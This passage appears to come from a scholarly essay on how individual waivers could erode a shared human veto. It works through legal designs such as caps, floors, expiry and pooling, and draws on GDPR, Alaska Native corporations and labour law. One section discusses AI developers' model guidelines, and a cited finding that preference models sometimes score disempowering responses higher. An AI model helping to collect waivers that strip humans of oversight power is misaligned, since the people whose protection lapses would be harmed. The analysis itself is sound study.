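The buyer may also know the running total when the holders don't. The bus driver could fairly say she had no idea how close the veto was to lapsing, but a firm that has recorded 599,999 waivers knows exactly what the next one will do. Its AI system might not have that information, since a model talking to one holder normally has no access to what other copies of it are doing. But the firm could easily connect them to a shared count, and if it chose not to, it could hardly use its ignorance as an excuse.

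Employees may also be less likely to notice what is happening. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes a warning from the software company Salesforce that an AI system might send emails that no sales manager had reviewed or approved. A firm could likewise collect hundreds of thousands of waivers without anyone on its staff reading a single conversation.

### Whether a million acceptances are one decision

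Suppose the bus driver agrees to sign, and an AI system accepts her waiver for the firm. The system does so because training and instructions have disposed it to accept waivers from informed, willing adults, so it would respond in the same way to anyone else in her position. The choice that matters is therefore whether to have a system that accepts such waivers at all, and that choice could make a difference of $10 billion. This is a good reply to the firm, which might otherwise borrow the driver's own defence that one more share makes no difference.

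AI models often have some randomness built in, so a model might accept one waiver and refuse another just like it, but this makes little difference to the overall result when there are many waivers. Suppose all million holders offer to sign. If the model accepts each with a 59% chance, the veto will almost certainly survive, and at 61% it will almost certainly lapse. Whoever sets the rate decides what happens to the veto, even though nobody can predict the answer to a particular holder.

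A more serious difficulty is that no copy of the model causes any other copy to accept. According to *causal decision theory*, an agent should consider only the effects of its own act, so a copy dealing with one holder could still truthfully say that its acceptance would change nothing. According to *evidential decision theory*, an agent should also consider what its act is evidence of. A copy that accepts has strong evidence that the others are accepting too, so it should take their acceptances into account. Philosophers have disagreed about such cases for decades.

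The dispute matters only for whether a single copy can be excused because its own decision made no difference. A developer who trains the model, or a firm that writes its instructions, causes all the acceptances at once, so neither has that excuse, whichever theory is right.

The argument gets weaker if holders deal with several unrelated models. The table shows how likely one model's policy of accepting waivers is to decide whether the veto survives. It assumes that holders are divided equally among the models, that everyone who deals with a given model offers to sign, and that every possible number of waivers through the other models is equally likely.

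| Number of models | Holders per model | Chance that one model's policy is decisive | Expected cost per waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100% | $10,000 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 25% | $12,500 |
| 20 | 50,000 | about 5% | about $10,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The expected harm of each waiver hardly changes under the single-policy argument, because a model's chance of being decisive rises roughly in proportion to the number of waivers it handles. But the argument does remove the excuse that the chance of making a difference is too small to bother with, which sounds reasonable when that chance is one in a million but not when it is one in four.

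With five models, each developer could still say that the veto would have ended anyway, if it knew that the other four models would accept everyone's waiver. Parfit's two gunmen are in the same position. The defence is weaker if the models are versions of one another or their developers copied the same methods, because their policies might then change together.

Organizations also applied a single policy to many people before AI. An insurer does this when it sends every customer the same form, and the firm that wrote to the veto holders did it too. The 400,000 who refused already had a plausible complaint against that firm, because it planned the whole set of waivers.

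The argument adds the most when nobody planned the combined result. Suppose 10,000 small firms each want waivers from 100 people, and all of them use the same AI model to negotiate. No firm comes near the threshold, and the firms may not know about each other, but together they collect a million waivers through one model. The complaint about planning doesn't apply to any of the firms, but the model's developer could have foreseen that its product would accept waivers from anyone who offered them.

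How much blame the developer deserves depends on what it could reasonably know. To keep a running total of waivers, it might have to monitor its customers' negotiations, and both the firms and the holders could object to that. It would have a better excuse if nobody had thought of its model as a way to collect waivers than if a regulator had already published a warning.

Nor does the argument show that a model should refuse every waiver. A policy of accepting 500,000 and then stopping would leave the veto intact and let half a million people keep their payments, but the model would need a reliable count and a fair way to choose among those who wanted to sign. (Whether the law should impose such a duty on AI systems is a question about caps.)

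### What developers tell their models to do

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave, and it comes close to the single-policy argument. Under it, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best as a policy towards all of them. The constitution also states that copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so their choices are highly correlated and their mistakes can compound.

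Anthropic uses this reasoning mainly for dangerous requests. Claude might refuse to explain how to make a weapon even if only one in a million of the people asking would use it. The harm in that case comes from a few bad users, and Claude can estimate the total by adding up what each might do. With the veto, there may be no bad users, and the effects of individual waivers could add up to zero until the threshold is reached. A model would have to work out what happens if everyone who sends the message gets what they want. The constitution's method allows for this, but a model trained mostly on cases of misuse might not do it.

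The constitution also gives high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI and urges great caution about giving AI systems power that people couldn't later take back. An irrevocable waiver of the veto would be a fairly clear example of giving them such power, at least once enough people had signed.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, whose 2025 version states that humanity should control how people use AI and how AI behaviour develops. It also commits the company not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. A firm could argue that one honest letter to one willing holder does neither, but that would be harder to argue about a million letters. How the commitment applies therefore depends on whether OpenAI judges each conversation separately or the campaign as a whole.

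These documents describe what the companies intend, but training may not fully achieve it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use during training to score possible responses. Although this model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential to disempower the user. Users also tend to rate such conversations highly, so a company that trains its models on short-term approval may be working against its own published aims. A buyer who disliked one developer's rules could also look for a model from another.

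### Consent to automated decisions in European law

European Union law already protects people against machine decisions, and people can waive that protection individually. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it.

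A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she gives explicit consent. Her consent works much like a waiver, with some limits. She can withdraw it at any time, and while it lasts she keeps the right to have a human intervene, to give her own view and to contest the decision. She cannot sign away her right to human intervention when she consents to automation.

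These safeguards protect each person who consents, but Article 22 does not limit how many people may do so. Suppose a bank gets 100,000 loan applications a year, and one loan officer can decide 1,000. If nobody consents to automated decisions, the bank needs 100 officers. If 99% consent, it needs one officer for the 1,000 applicants who refuse, and perhaps another for customers who ask a human to intervene. All the customers keep their full legal rights, but they depend on one or two officers who see few ordinary applications and may have little basis for disagreeing with the system. If half the customers withdrew their consent the next year, the bank would need about 50 officers and might struggle to find them, so consent that each person can revoke may still be hard for many people to revoke at once.

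In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal replaces the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of three conditions under which companies may make them. Explicit consent remains one of the three. The bigger change is that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. A bank that could rely on this would have much less need to ask for consent, so its customers might lose the human decision without waiving anything.

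## Caps, floors and time limits on waiving

European law lets any number of bank customers consent to automated decisions. To protect something the customers share, a legislature would have to limit the total number of consents, which it could do in several ways short of a ban.

### Between free waiver and a full ban

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways for the law to protect an entitlement. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement must pay a price the holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or destroy it without the holder's agreement if they pay a price set by a court or another public body. Under an *inalienability rule*, the holder may not sell it, even willingly. All three can apply to the same house. The owner may sell it to a neighbour, the government may take it for a road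 at an official price, and a sale the owner agrees to while drunk is invalid.

The last example shows that an inalienability rule can be a partial ban. *Limited Inalienability Rules* (Porat and Sugarman, 2019) draws on the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman's work on partial limits. For instance, a person may donate a kidney but not sell it, while an insolvent person may sell valuable property but not give it away.

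A legislature could allow only unpaid waivers of the veto, as with kidney donations. A holder who thought the veto was foolish could still give up her share, but the bus driver, who wanted the money, would keep hers. The rule would also cover a promise to pay only pivotal holders, since that is an offer of payment even if the money never falls due. It would fail if firms could disguise their payments, for example as discounts for customers who had waived.

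Calabresi and Melamed warn that limits on sale can benefit people other than those they are supposed to help. Zoning that preserves open space, for example, may make poor people happier in the long run, but it also raises the price of suburban housing, and its real aim may be to benefit people who already live in the suburbs. Anyone proposing a limit on waivers should therefore have to explain who gains from it.

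### A cap on the number of waivers

A cap makes further waivers void once a set number of people have signed. If the legislature caps veto waivers at 500,000, the total stays 100,000 short of the threshold. The veto would still stand if another 99,999 shares dropped out, perhaps because of forged signatures or lost records.

A cap would also remove most of the demand for waivers. A firm that wants to end the veto gains nothing from 500,000 of them, so if it expects the cap to hold, it would buy only waivers that were useful one at a time. If the firm bears the cost of consulting the holders and each waiver saves it $8, it might offer $7 a share. A firm that offered $500 would probably be betting that the legislature would raise the cap or that officials would miscount.

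Suppose again that the lowest prices the million holders would accept to sign are spread evenly between $0 and $10. If the price is $7, then 700,000 people want to sign, but 200,000 of them can't.

| How the places go | Who waives | What each keeps | What the firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come | The first 500,000 to answer | $7 | $3.5 million |
| Lottery | A random 500,000 of the 700,000 | $7 | $3.5 million |
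| Auction in which the lowest price wins | Those who would accept $5 or less | $5 | $2.5 million |
| Auction of permits to waive | Those who would accept $5 or less | $5, after paying $2 for a permit | $3.5 million |

Giving out places first come, first served favours people who decide quickly. The bus driver thought about her letter for a week, as one would hope of someone giving up a right, and the places might have gone by then. A lottery gives everyone the same five-in-seven chance, but if 50,000 of the applicants badly needed the money, about 14,000 of them would not get a place.

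Both auctions select the people who mind waiving least. If holders compete by asking for less, the firm saves $1 million. If the state sells permits instead, each permit sells for $2, because a holder who would accept $5 gains $2 by selling at $7. The state then receives the $1 million, which is more than enough to compensate the 200,000 people turned away, who each missed a gain of at most $2. Calabresi and Melamed describe a similar rule for pollution, under which neighbours may stop a factory from polluting if they compensate it.

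People who will accept very little are often poor. This does little harm if the veto survives, since everyone is still protected. But if an auction allocated places for waiving a limit on working hours, it would tend to give the longest hours to the poorest workers.

### Why an announced cap can start a rush

A person who may waive a right at any time can wait to decide until she knows more. Suppose a worker has an even chance of needing extra money next year. If she needs it, waiving the right would leave her $100 better off, and if she doesn't, it would leave her $60 worse off. Waiving now is worth $20 to her on average, but waiting until she knows is worth $50, because she can then waive only if she needs the money.

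With a cap, she may find no places left if she waits. If she thinks there is a 70% chance of this, waiting is worth only $15, so she signs now. In this example, she signs now whenever she thinks the chance is above 60%. Each person who signs early gives others more reason to fear missing out, so a cap could bring in signatures from people who would never have signed without it.

The danger is greater if the legislature announces the cap before it takes effect. Suppose 300,000 people have waived when the legislature announces a cap that will begin in three months. If the firm can collect another 300,000 waivers in that time, the veto will be gone before the cap takes effect. Applying the cap from the day of the announcement would prevent this. A lottery with a long application period would remove the advantage of applying early, though people who were unsure would still have to decide by the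 deadline.

A cap on a total can start a race to use it up, as it did in Alaska's halibut fishery. Until 1995, regulators set a total catch for the whole fleet, and boats rushed to catch as much as they could before the fleet reached it. The cap limited the catch, but by the early 1990s the season in the main fishing areas had shrunk to a few openings of about 24 hours each.

### A cap on how much one party may collect

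In 1995 the regulators gave individual holders a percentage of each year's catch of halibut and sablefish. Holders could fish their quota when they chose, which ended the race, and they could also sell it. To stop a few companies from buying most of the quota, the rules limited each holder to between 0.5% and 1.5% of the halibut quota, depending on the area, and to 1% of the sablefish quota. The rules made an exception for people whose original allocation was larger.

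These limits kept ownership fairly widely spread but didn't control where the owners lived. In small coastal villages, some residents sold their quota and others moved away and took it with them. In 2004 the regulators let 42 small communities on the Gulf of Alaska set up non-profit bodies to buy quota and lease it to residents. Together these bodies could hold up to 21% of the quota in an area. Few bought any in the first ten years, partly because quota had become much more expensive.

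Selling quota is a transfer, not a waiver, so the comparison with the veto is loose. Other troubles, including low salmon prices, also contributed to the villages' decline. But the case shows that a limit on each buyer can achieve its own aim without preventing a different shared loss. It also suggests that keeping an entitlement in a community is cheaper than buying it back.

A similar limit would protect the veto even less. Ending the veto takes 600,000 waivers, so if no firm could collect more than 50,000, at least twelve would have to take part. Each would prefer to let the other eleven pay, so the buyers would have some of the trouble coordinating that the holders normally have. The law would have to treat companies under common control as one, or a single owner could set up twelve subsidiaries. Even then, the veto would end once enough waivers had been collected, no matter who had collected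 them. The 10,000 small firms that each use the same AI model to collect a hundred waivers would all be far below the limit.

### Floors and conditional waivers

A floor is the part of an entitlement that each person must keep. Davidov reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed one for employment, under which workers couldn't waive some rights but could sell others to their employer. Davidov suggests something similar for working time in Britain. Nobody could agree to work more than 50 hours a week, but a worker could waive a stricter 45-hour limit under certain conditions. These include extra pay at a legal minimum rate and perhaps a union's approval, a time limit and additional rest later.

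A floor is easier to apply than a cap because it doesn't require counting waivers. However many people waive the 45-hour limit, each of them still has the 50-hour one. But everyone could still end up at 50 hours, including workers who would rather stay at 45 but find that employers prefer people willing to work more. Whoever sets the floor should therefore assume that it may become the norm.

Someone also has to measure what each person has kept. Davidov points out that a person who works 20 hours a week for each of three employers works 60 hours, although no single employer has broken a 50-hour limit. He suggests that an app could record her hours and notify all three employers when she reaches the limit.

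A floor that specifies only how much of a shared protection each person keeps, and not which part, may not preserve that protection. Suppose the veto covers ten subjects, such as access to courts and ownership of land, and each holder may waive her share on up to four of them. A firm could ask everyone to waive the same one. If 600,000 people gave up their share on access to courts, the veto on that subject would lapse, even though each of them still had a share on at least six others. To prevent this, the law would have to name the subjects on which nobody may waive their share.

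A person can also lose the protection of a floor by giving up the status it depends on. Davidov imagines an employer who offers a worker 50% more pay if she agrees to count as an independent contractor, although the job stays the same. If the law allowed this, she would lose every right that depends on being an employee, including the ones she couldn't have waived separately. Davidov would prohibit the deal despite the higher pay. Similarly, a floor for human standing would have to include legal personhood, because someone without it can't go to court to enforce any other right.

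Conditions can also apply to the waiver itself. The labour law scholar Cynthia Estlund proposed *conditional waivability* for some terms of employment, in an article about arbitration agreements and non-compete covenants. Davidov would presume that the employer imposed the waiver unless the employer proves otherwise with evidence beyond the wording of the contract. He would also require compensation that might plausibly be worth as much to the worker as the right, because nobody freely gives up a £1,000 claim for £900.

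The British law that let employees trade rights for shares in their company included a condition of this kind. An employee had to receive advice from an independent adviser, paid for by the company, at least seven days before agreeing. Such advice may well prevent bad bargains, but it would have done little to save the veto, because an honest adviser would have told the bus driver that her one share of it was very unlikely to matter.

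Davidov also mentions a condition that harm to others be minimal. This is the one that could protect the veto, but the harm from one person's waiver depends on how many other people waive, so in practice the condition requires a cap or something like it.

### A charge equal to the harm

The state could charge recipients for the harm that waivers do, instead of limiting the number of waivers. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a landowner who sells to a polluter, which lowers the value of his neighbours' land. The neighbours are too numerous to get together and pay him not to sell. The state could tax each sale by its estimate of their loss, and sales worth more than the harm would still go ahead.

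Charging for each waiver works well when the loss builds up steadily. In the shared legal defence example, each waiver cost the group $10,000, so the state could charge that amount. The same charge is right for the first waiver and the last, so officials don't have to decide how many to allow.

A threshold makes the charge much harder to set. For a holder who had no idea how many others would sign, the expected harm of one waiver to the veto was also $10,000. But a firm that plans to collect 600,000 waivers knows it will cause a $10 billion loss, and at $10,000 each it would pay only $6 billion in charges. Covering the loss would take a charge of about $16,667 per waiver, and at that rate a small firm that took a hundred waivers and did no harm would owe nearly $1.7 million.

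A deposit would avoid some of this. Each recipient would pay $16,667 for every waiver and get the money back if the veto was still in place when the waiver expired. The small firm would still have to raise the money at the start, and could lose it because of what other firms did.

A legal minimum price, like the minimum pay in Davidov's proposal, would cost the firm the same but give the money to the people who signed. If the firm paid 600,000 holders $16,667 each and the veto lapsed, each of them would end up $6,667 ahead, while the other 400,000 would each end up $10,000 behind. Everyone would then have a strong reason to sign, so a high price can protect sellers while making those who refuse worse off.

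Calabresi and Melamed prefer banning a sale to charging for the harm it does to others in two kinds of case. In the first, the sale would harm so many people that no buyer could probably pay the charge, so setting up a system to calculate it would be wasteful. In the second, the harm has no price that people would accept as objective, such as the distress of seeing someone sell himself into slavery. To charge for waiving a real veto, officials would have to estimate the harm of living under rules that humans could no longer block, and the charge would be only as accurate as their estimate.

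### Expiry and the right to revoke

If waivers expire, the protection can return without anyone organising a campaign. Suppose 700,000 veto waivers are in force, each lasts five years, and holders signed them at an even rate. About 140,000 would expire each year. If nobody signed or renewed for a year, the total would fall to 560,000 and the veto would come back.

This helps less when a short gap can do lasting damage. The firms need the veto to be absent only on the day the rule-makers vote. The legislature could make any rule passed while the veto was absent expire when the veto returned, but some effects would still be permanent, such as the sale of a public asset to a firm that had since broken it up.

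Porat and Sugarman propose a *limited inalienability rule*. It lets a holder transfer her entitlement but gives her a right to revoke the transfer, and she can't sign that right away. If she revokes, she returns what she was paid and owes no penalty. Many consumers already have such a right for a few days after buying from a door-to-door seller. Similarly, a defendant in American federal court may withdraw a guilty plea for any reason before the court accepts it.

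The right to revoke gives a seller time to learn more, respond to a change in her circumstances or regret the deal. It also gives the buyer a reason to explain the deal properly and pay well, because an unhappy seller can undo it. But buyers take on more risk, and a seller might threaten to revoke just to get more money.

These benefits go mainly to the seller. Porat and Sugarman admit that the rule looks useless against harm to other people, since someone who didn't care about them when she signed probably won't care later. But they argue that the delay lets those people intervene. If a poor country's government sold its cultural treasures with no thought for later citizens, a future government could take them back.

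Suppose 700,000 holders have accepted $2,000 each and have a year to revoke before their waivers take effect. At least 100,001 of them, just over one in seven, would have to revoke to save the veto. Each would have to give back $2,000, with almost no chance that her decision would determine whether the veto survived. The bus driver would decide not to revoke for the same reason she signed.

Other holders could offer to cover the refunds. This would cost $200 million, or $200 for each of the million holders, and would save something worth $10,000 to each. Every holder would gain if somebody could organise it, but each would rather the others paid. Porat and Sugarman accept in a footnote that their rule would be a poor solution to problems such as the overuse of public resources, which have much the same structure.

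American copyright law contains a strong version of the right. Under the Copyright Act of 1976, an author who has transferred a copyright can end the transfer after 35 years, whatever she agreed in the contract. She loses the right if she doesn't use it within five years. The provision covers authors' transfers from 1978 onwards, so the first terminations could take effect in 2013.

Authors seem to use the termination right for only a small fraction of the works that qualify. Works an employee created as part of a job don't qualify. Most works earn little after 35 years, so there is often nothing worth recovering. An author must also give notice at least two years ahead and record it with the US Copyright Office. The number of recorded notices understates the right's effect, because an author can use the possibility of termination to negotiate a better contract without filing a notice.

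Even so, copyright gives little reason to expect that one holder in seven would revoke. An author who ends a transfer gets back something she can sell again, whatever other authors do, whereas a veto holder who revokes needs 100,000 other people to do the same. If people seldom revoke when they would gain from it themselves, a right to revoke probably won't protect something whose value goes almost entirely to others.

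### Waivers that depend on the total

The legislature could also write a limit into every waiver, so that it takes effect only while the total number of waivers is no more than 500,000. But if the next signature after that suspended all the waivers, a single opponent of the scheme could undo half a million agreements by signing one herself.

It would be better to reduce the effect of each waiver as more people signed. If 800,000 people signed, each waiver could count as five-eighths of one, and the total would still be 500,000. Each person who signed would keep three-eighths of a share and receive five-eighths of the payment. Nobody would be turned away, so there would be no reason to rush to sign.

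Some rights can't be divided like this. A vote can count for three-eighths, and a worker could waive a limit on her hours for five months out of eight, but a court and an arbitrator can't each decide part of the same unfair dismissal. Holders and firms also wouldn't know how much a waiver was worth until signing had closed.

### What someone applying a cap would need to know

To apply a cap, a regulator needs to know how many people have waived and at what number the protection fails. For the veto, both numbers could be exact, because the law that creates it can state the threshold and provide that no waiver takes effect until an official enters it in a register. Without registration, the count might come too late. An AI system that can make a million offers in an afternoon could raise the total from 450,000 to 700,000 between weekly reports.

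Most protections have no threshold written in a statute. For example, nobody knows how many workers can sign arbitration clauses before the courts produce too few rulings to be useful. Suppose the veto were only a convention, and the regulator's best guess was that rule-makers would start to ignore it at about 600,000 waivers. If that guess has a standard error (the typical size of a mistake) of 40,000, the count of waivers has a standard error of 30,000, and the two errors are independent, then the combined standard error is √(40,000² + 30,000²) = 50,000.

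A cap of 500,000 then leaves a margin of two standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed and people use every place under the cap, the risk is as follows.

| Cap | Chance that the veto fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2.3% | about $230 million |
| 450,000 | 0.13% | about $13.5 million |
| 400,000 | 0.003% | about $320,000 |
| 350,000 | 0.00003% | about $3,000 |

Each waiver in this example saves the firm at most $8, so lowering the cap by 50,000 gives up no more than $400,000 in benefits. Lowering it from 500,000 to 450,000 is worth more than five hundred times that amount. Lowering it again to 400,000 is also clearly worthwhile, but a third cut of the same size roughly breaks even. Real mistakes may be larger than a bell curve implies, which is a reason to set the cap lower still. When the possible loss is this large and each waiver is worth so little, a regulator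 who doesn't know the threshold should stay well below it.

Someone also has to stop the first waiver above the cap. The law could treat it as void, but a firm might act on it anyway, and the person who signed might never learn that it was void. Requiring recipients to refuse any waiver above the cap would help. A regulator can inspect a few firms much more easily than a million holders, and nobody would be punished for offering to sign.

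An AI system that negotiates for a firm would have to check the register before accepting a waiver, and refuse if it couldn't get an answer. Checking is not enough when many copies work at once. If the cap is 500,000, and 10,000 copies all read a total of 499,990 and each accept one waiver, the total becomes 509,990. Each copy would have to reserve a place before accepting, as an airline's booking system holds a seat while a customer pays.

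The duty would have to cover every recipient, since otherwise a firm could switch to a model whose developer didn't build in the check. A developer acting alone could still make its own models refuse once they had accepted a certain number of waivers, but without a shared register it wouldn't know how many other companies' models had accepted.

The regulator should publish the total but not the names, because a list of people who hadn't signed would tell a buyer whom to approach. A public total might worsen a rush for the last places, but it would also give holders the information the bus driver lacked when she worked out what her share was worth.

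## Pooling: letting holders decide together

The bus driver would have known from a published count how close the veto was to lapsing, but she would still have been deciding only about her own share. In a *pool*, holders can give up an entitlement only by a joint decision, which they make themselves or leave to a representative. The firm would then have to ask her whether the whole veto should end, on terms that apply to everyone.

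### How a joint vote changes the bus driver's answer

Suppose the firm offers $2,000 a share, and let *q* be the chance that her answer decides whether the veto survives. If holders sign separately, she gets the money whatever the others do, so signing is worth

$2,000 − *q* × $10,000.

This is positive unless *q* is more than one in five. Among a million holders, *q* is usually tiny, so she signs.

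Now suppose the firm has to put its offer to a vote. If a majority accepts, every holder gets $2,000 and the veto ends. If not, nobody gets anything. Voting yes is worth

*q* × ($2,000 − $10,000).

Her vote is still very unlikely to decide the outcome, but a yes vote is now just as unlikely to bring her any money. She does better by voting no however small *q* is, and so does everyone else in her position. An offer below $10,000 a share would fail, so the firm would have to pay more than $10 billion in total, as it would if one person owned the whole veto.

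Unlike a ban, a pool still allows deals that benefit both sides. If the new rules were worth $15 billion to the firm, it could offer $12,000 a share. The holders would gain $2 billion in total and the firm would gain $3 billion.

Pooling works only if a holder receives the same payment however she votes. In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours decided by a joint vote, and the developer still won by promising money for individual votes. A joint vote therefore needs a secret ballot, an effective ban on side payments, or a binding agreement among the holders.

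Pooling also works best when holders have similar amounts to lose. Suppose 600,000 holders would each lose $4,000 without the veto and the other 400,000 would each lose $19,000, again a total of $10 billion. An offer of $5,000 a share would pass by 600,000 votes to 400,000. The majority would gain $1,000 each, the minority would lose $14,000 each, and holders as a group would lose $5 billion.

Holders can run a pool in at least three ways.

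| Design | Who can end the veto | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A vote before any waiver | A majority, and then individual holders | Win the vote, then collect 600,000 waivers |
| A representative who bargains for all | The representative | Reach a deal with one person or committee |
| A trust that holds the veto | The trustee, within the terms of the trust | Persuade the trustee or get the terms changed |

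### Alaska Native shares and the vote that must come first

In 1971, the US Congress extinguished the land claims of Alaska's indigenous peoples. In return, it gave $962.5 million and title to 44 million acres to new corporations whose shareholders were Alaska Natives. *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* (Blair, 2016) explains that nobody could sell these shares for twenty years, after which they were to become ordinary stock. As 1991 approached, Native leaders persuaded Congress to change this. The changes, known as the 1987 amendments, became law in February 1988.

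Under the U.S. Code, the ban on selling now continues at each corporation until its shareholders vote to end it. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for considering amendments and resolutions* makes such a vote hard to win by surprise:

- Ending the ban takes a majority of all the votes that exist, and not just of those cast. A corporation can raise this to as much as two-thirds.
- Shareholders must receive written notice between 50 and 60 days before the meeting.
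- Shareholders with a quarter of the votes can force the board to hold a vote.

If shareholders vote to keep the ban, the board has to wait five years before proposing again to end it, and shareholders have to wait two years before petitioning to end it.

Some corporations had a year after the amendments to choose the opposite default. Under that default, their ban would end in December 1991 unless shareholders voted to extend it indefinitely or for one to fifty years.

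No Native corporation had made its shares saleable by 2016, according to Blair, who was then a vice president of the Alaska Federation of Natives. This fits the theory that people who decide together will refuse what they might accept separately, but apathy could produce the same result. Blair says corporations with many shareholders struggle to reach a quorum, and many offer door prizes to people who attend or send a proxy. If holders of only 45% of the votes take part, the ban on selling shares survives even if all of them want to end it. To tell support for the ban from apathy, one would need to know how many corporations had held a vote and what the results were.

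Votes on issuing new shares are better evidence of what shareholders want. Six of the twelve regional corporations in Alaska have voted to issue shares to people born after the 1971 settlement, although each new share dilutes the old ones. Three of the six had done so by 1992, when the change still needed a majority of all eligible votes, cast or not, just as ending the ban does. At those three, at least, enough shareholders took part to pass something they wanted. A corporation can also issue shares that return to it when the holder dies, and then give them to someone younger. This partly solves the problem of people who weren't yet born when the others decided.

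One weakness of the Alaskan design is that the vote lifts the ban on selling without approving any particular sale. Once it passes, a buyer can approach shareholders one at a time and again use any of the methods of divide and conquer. A veto holder who understood this would vote against allowing waivers even if she expected good offers, because they might get worse once her neighbours were free to sign. Holders would be safer voting on a specific offer that names the price and pays everyone.

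### Consent by indigenous communities

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) applies a similar idea to land. It calls on states to seek a people's free, prior and informed consent, through the people's own institutions, before approving projects that affect its land. The declaration isn't binding on its own, and many governments interpret it as requiring consultation without granting a veto. Canada's Supreme Court has held that the duty to consult gives indigenous groups no veto over a project while their claim to the land is unproven.

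Even so, some communities have refused large sums. In 2015, a company planning a gas terminal in British Columbia offered the Lax Kw'alaams, a First Nation of about 3,600 people, benefits worth C$1.15 billion over forty years, or about C$320,000 per member. The members turned it down at a series of meetings, largely out of concern for salmon. At that price, a buyer approaching them separately would very likely have collected most of their signatures.

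The community elected new leaders later that year, talks resumed, and in 2017 the leaders signed agreements supporting the project. The company cancelled it a few months later for commercial reasons. People may have changed their minds because the terms improved, which is how bargaining should work, but a buyer who can keep making offers after each refusal needs the group to accept only once.

In 2013, India's Supreme Court ruled that village assemblies should consider whether a bauxite mine in the Niyamgiri hills would interfere with local people's religious and forest rights. The state government chose twelve assemblies, and all twelve rejected the mine. Campaigners complained that many more villages had a stake. If the twelve had voted yes, the others might have lost the hills without being asked, so whoever chooses the members of a pool has much power over its decision.

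Philippine law goes further than the declaration by defining consent as the consensus of all members of a community under its own customs. On Mount Canatuan, a mining company relied on the consent of a council of elders, but the traditional leader of the local Subanon people said the council had no authority to speak for them. Under a strict rule of consensus, a company that can't persuade everyone has a strong incentive to seek a more agreeable body that claims to represent everyone.

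These disputes became well known because people resisted, so they aren't a fair sample. They show that a joint consent requirement can block a project when somebody enforces it, but not how often communities sign agreements that most members dislike.

### A representative who bargains for everyone

From 1937, the J.I. Case Company offered each worker at its plant in Rock Island, Illinois, the same one-year contract, and about three-quarters of them accepted. Workers could keep their jobs without signing, and nobody claimed that the company had used pressure. While contracts signed in August 1941 were still in force, a union asked to represent the workers and won an election. The company refused to bargain over anything the individual contracts covered until those contracts expired.

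In *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer can't use individual contracts to delay collective bargaining or limit its results, however good the reasons for signing them. Once a collective agreement exists, a worker gets all its benefits "even if on his own he would yield to less favorable terms". The Court compared the agreement to a railway's published rates, which a customer can't sign away in a private deal.

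At Rock Island, three-quarters of the workers had signed individual contracts, yet the union won when they voted together. These results are consistent, because signing a contract wasn't a vote against a union. They illustrate why a firm with 600,000 signatures can't claim to know how the holders would have voted on the veto.

Many countries apply the same principle to rights that come from statute. Under European Union rules on working time, employers and unions can agree to average the 48-hour week over up to a year, or to move rest breaks if workers get equivalent rest later. A worker can't agree to such changes on her own, although the rules have also allowed individual opt-outs from the 48-hour limit, as in Britain. A union can weigh what a change would cost all its members and ask for something in return.

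Much depends on who represents the holders. In Japan, employers need a collective agreement to exceed some legal limits, and must have one before asking for overtime beyond the normal legal hours. If no union represents most of the employees, an individual who represents the majority can sign the agreement. Only about one in six Japanese workers belongs to a union, so employers often deal with these individuals. Yamakawa (2026), in *Relaxation Of Mandatory Rules Through Collective And Individual Agreements*, finds that the law does too little to ensure that they are independent of the employer or democratically chosen. A government council is discussing reforms.

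Britain also lets employers agree changes to working-time rights with non-union representatives, but *Waiver of statutory employment rights in the United Kingdom* (Collins, 2026) finds no evidence that any employer has done so. British unions haven't sought the power to bargain rights away either. Employers may have shown no interest because they can already get individual workers to opt out of the 48-hour limit. If so, a pool may go unused when individual waivers are still available. At Rock Island, the collective agreement mattered because it overrode the individual contracts.

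Dal Bó finds that nobody can capture a decision for free if a single agent makes it and that agent reflects the group's preferences. An ordinary representative may not reflect them. In the veto example, a representative who holds one share personally loses $10,000 when the veto ends, so a secret payment of $20,000 would leave her better off for giving away something worth $10 billion. She may be too honest to take it, but the firm now has to find only one dishonest person, and it could offer her a well-paid job instead of a bribe.

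Many unions reduce this risk by having members vote on any deal their negotiators reach. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the firm captures the representative and a 5% chance that the members would approve a bad deal. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.5%. They often won't be independent, because members learn about the deal mainly from the person who negotiated it. Letting an opposing group of holders send its own account with the ballot would help, as would paying the representative enough that she had something to lose.

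### A trust that pays out income

In a trust, a trustee holds the entitlement and the beneficiaries receive what it earns. A veto earns nothing by itself, but a trustee could sell consent to particular changes. Suppose a new rule would be worth $300 million to the firms and would cost each holder $100, or $100 million altogether. The trustee could allow it for $200 million and pay every holder $200. Each holder would come out $100 ahead, and the group would keep the veto for the next proposal.

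In 1976, Alaskans amended their constitution to pool part of the state's oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund, whose principal the state may use only for income-producing investments. Since 1982, the fund has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend. Residents have no share in the fund to sell, so nobody can buy them out one by one.

The principal has proved safer than the income. In 2016, with oil revenue down, the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend. The state's highest court upheld the veto the next year because the constitution leaves each year's payment to the normal budget process. A trust for human standing would need legal protection for its payments to beneficiaries as well as for its principal.

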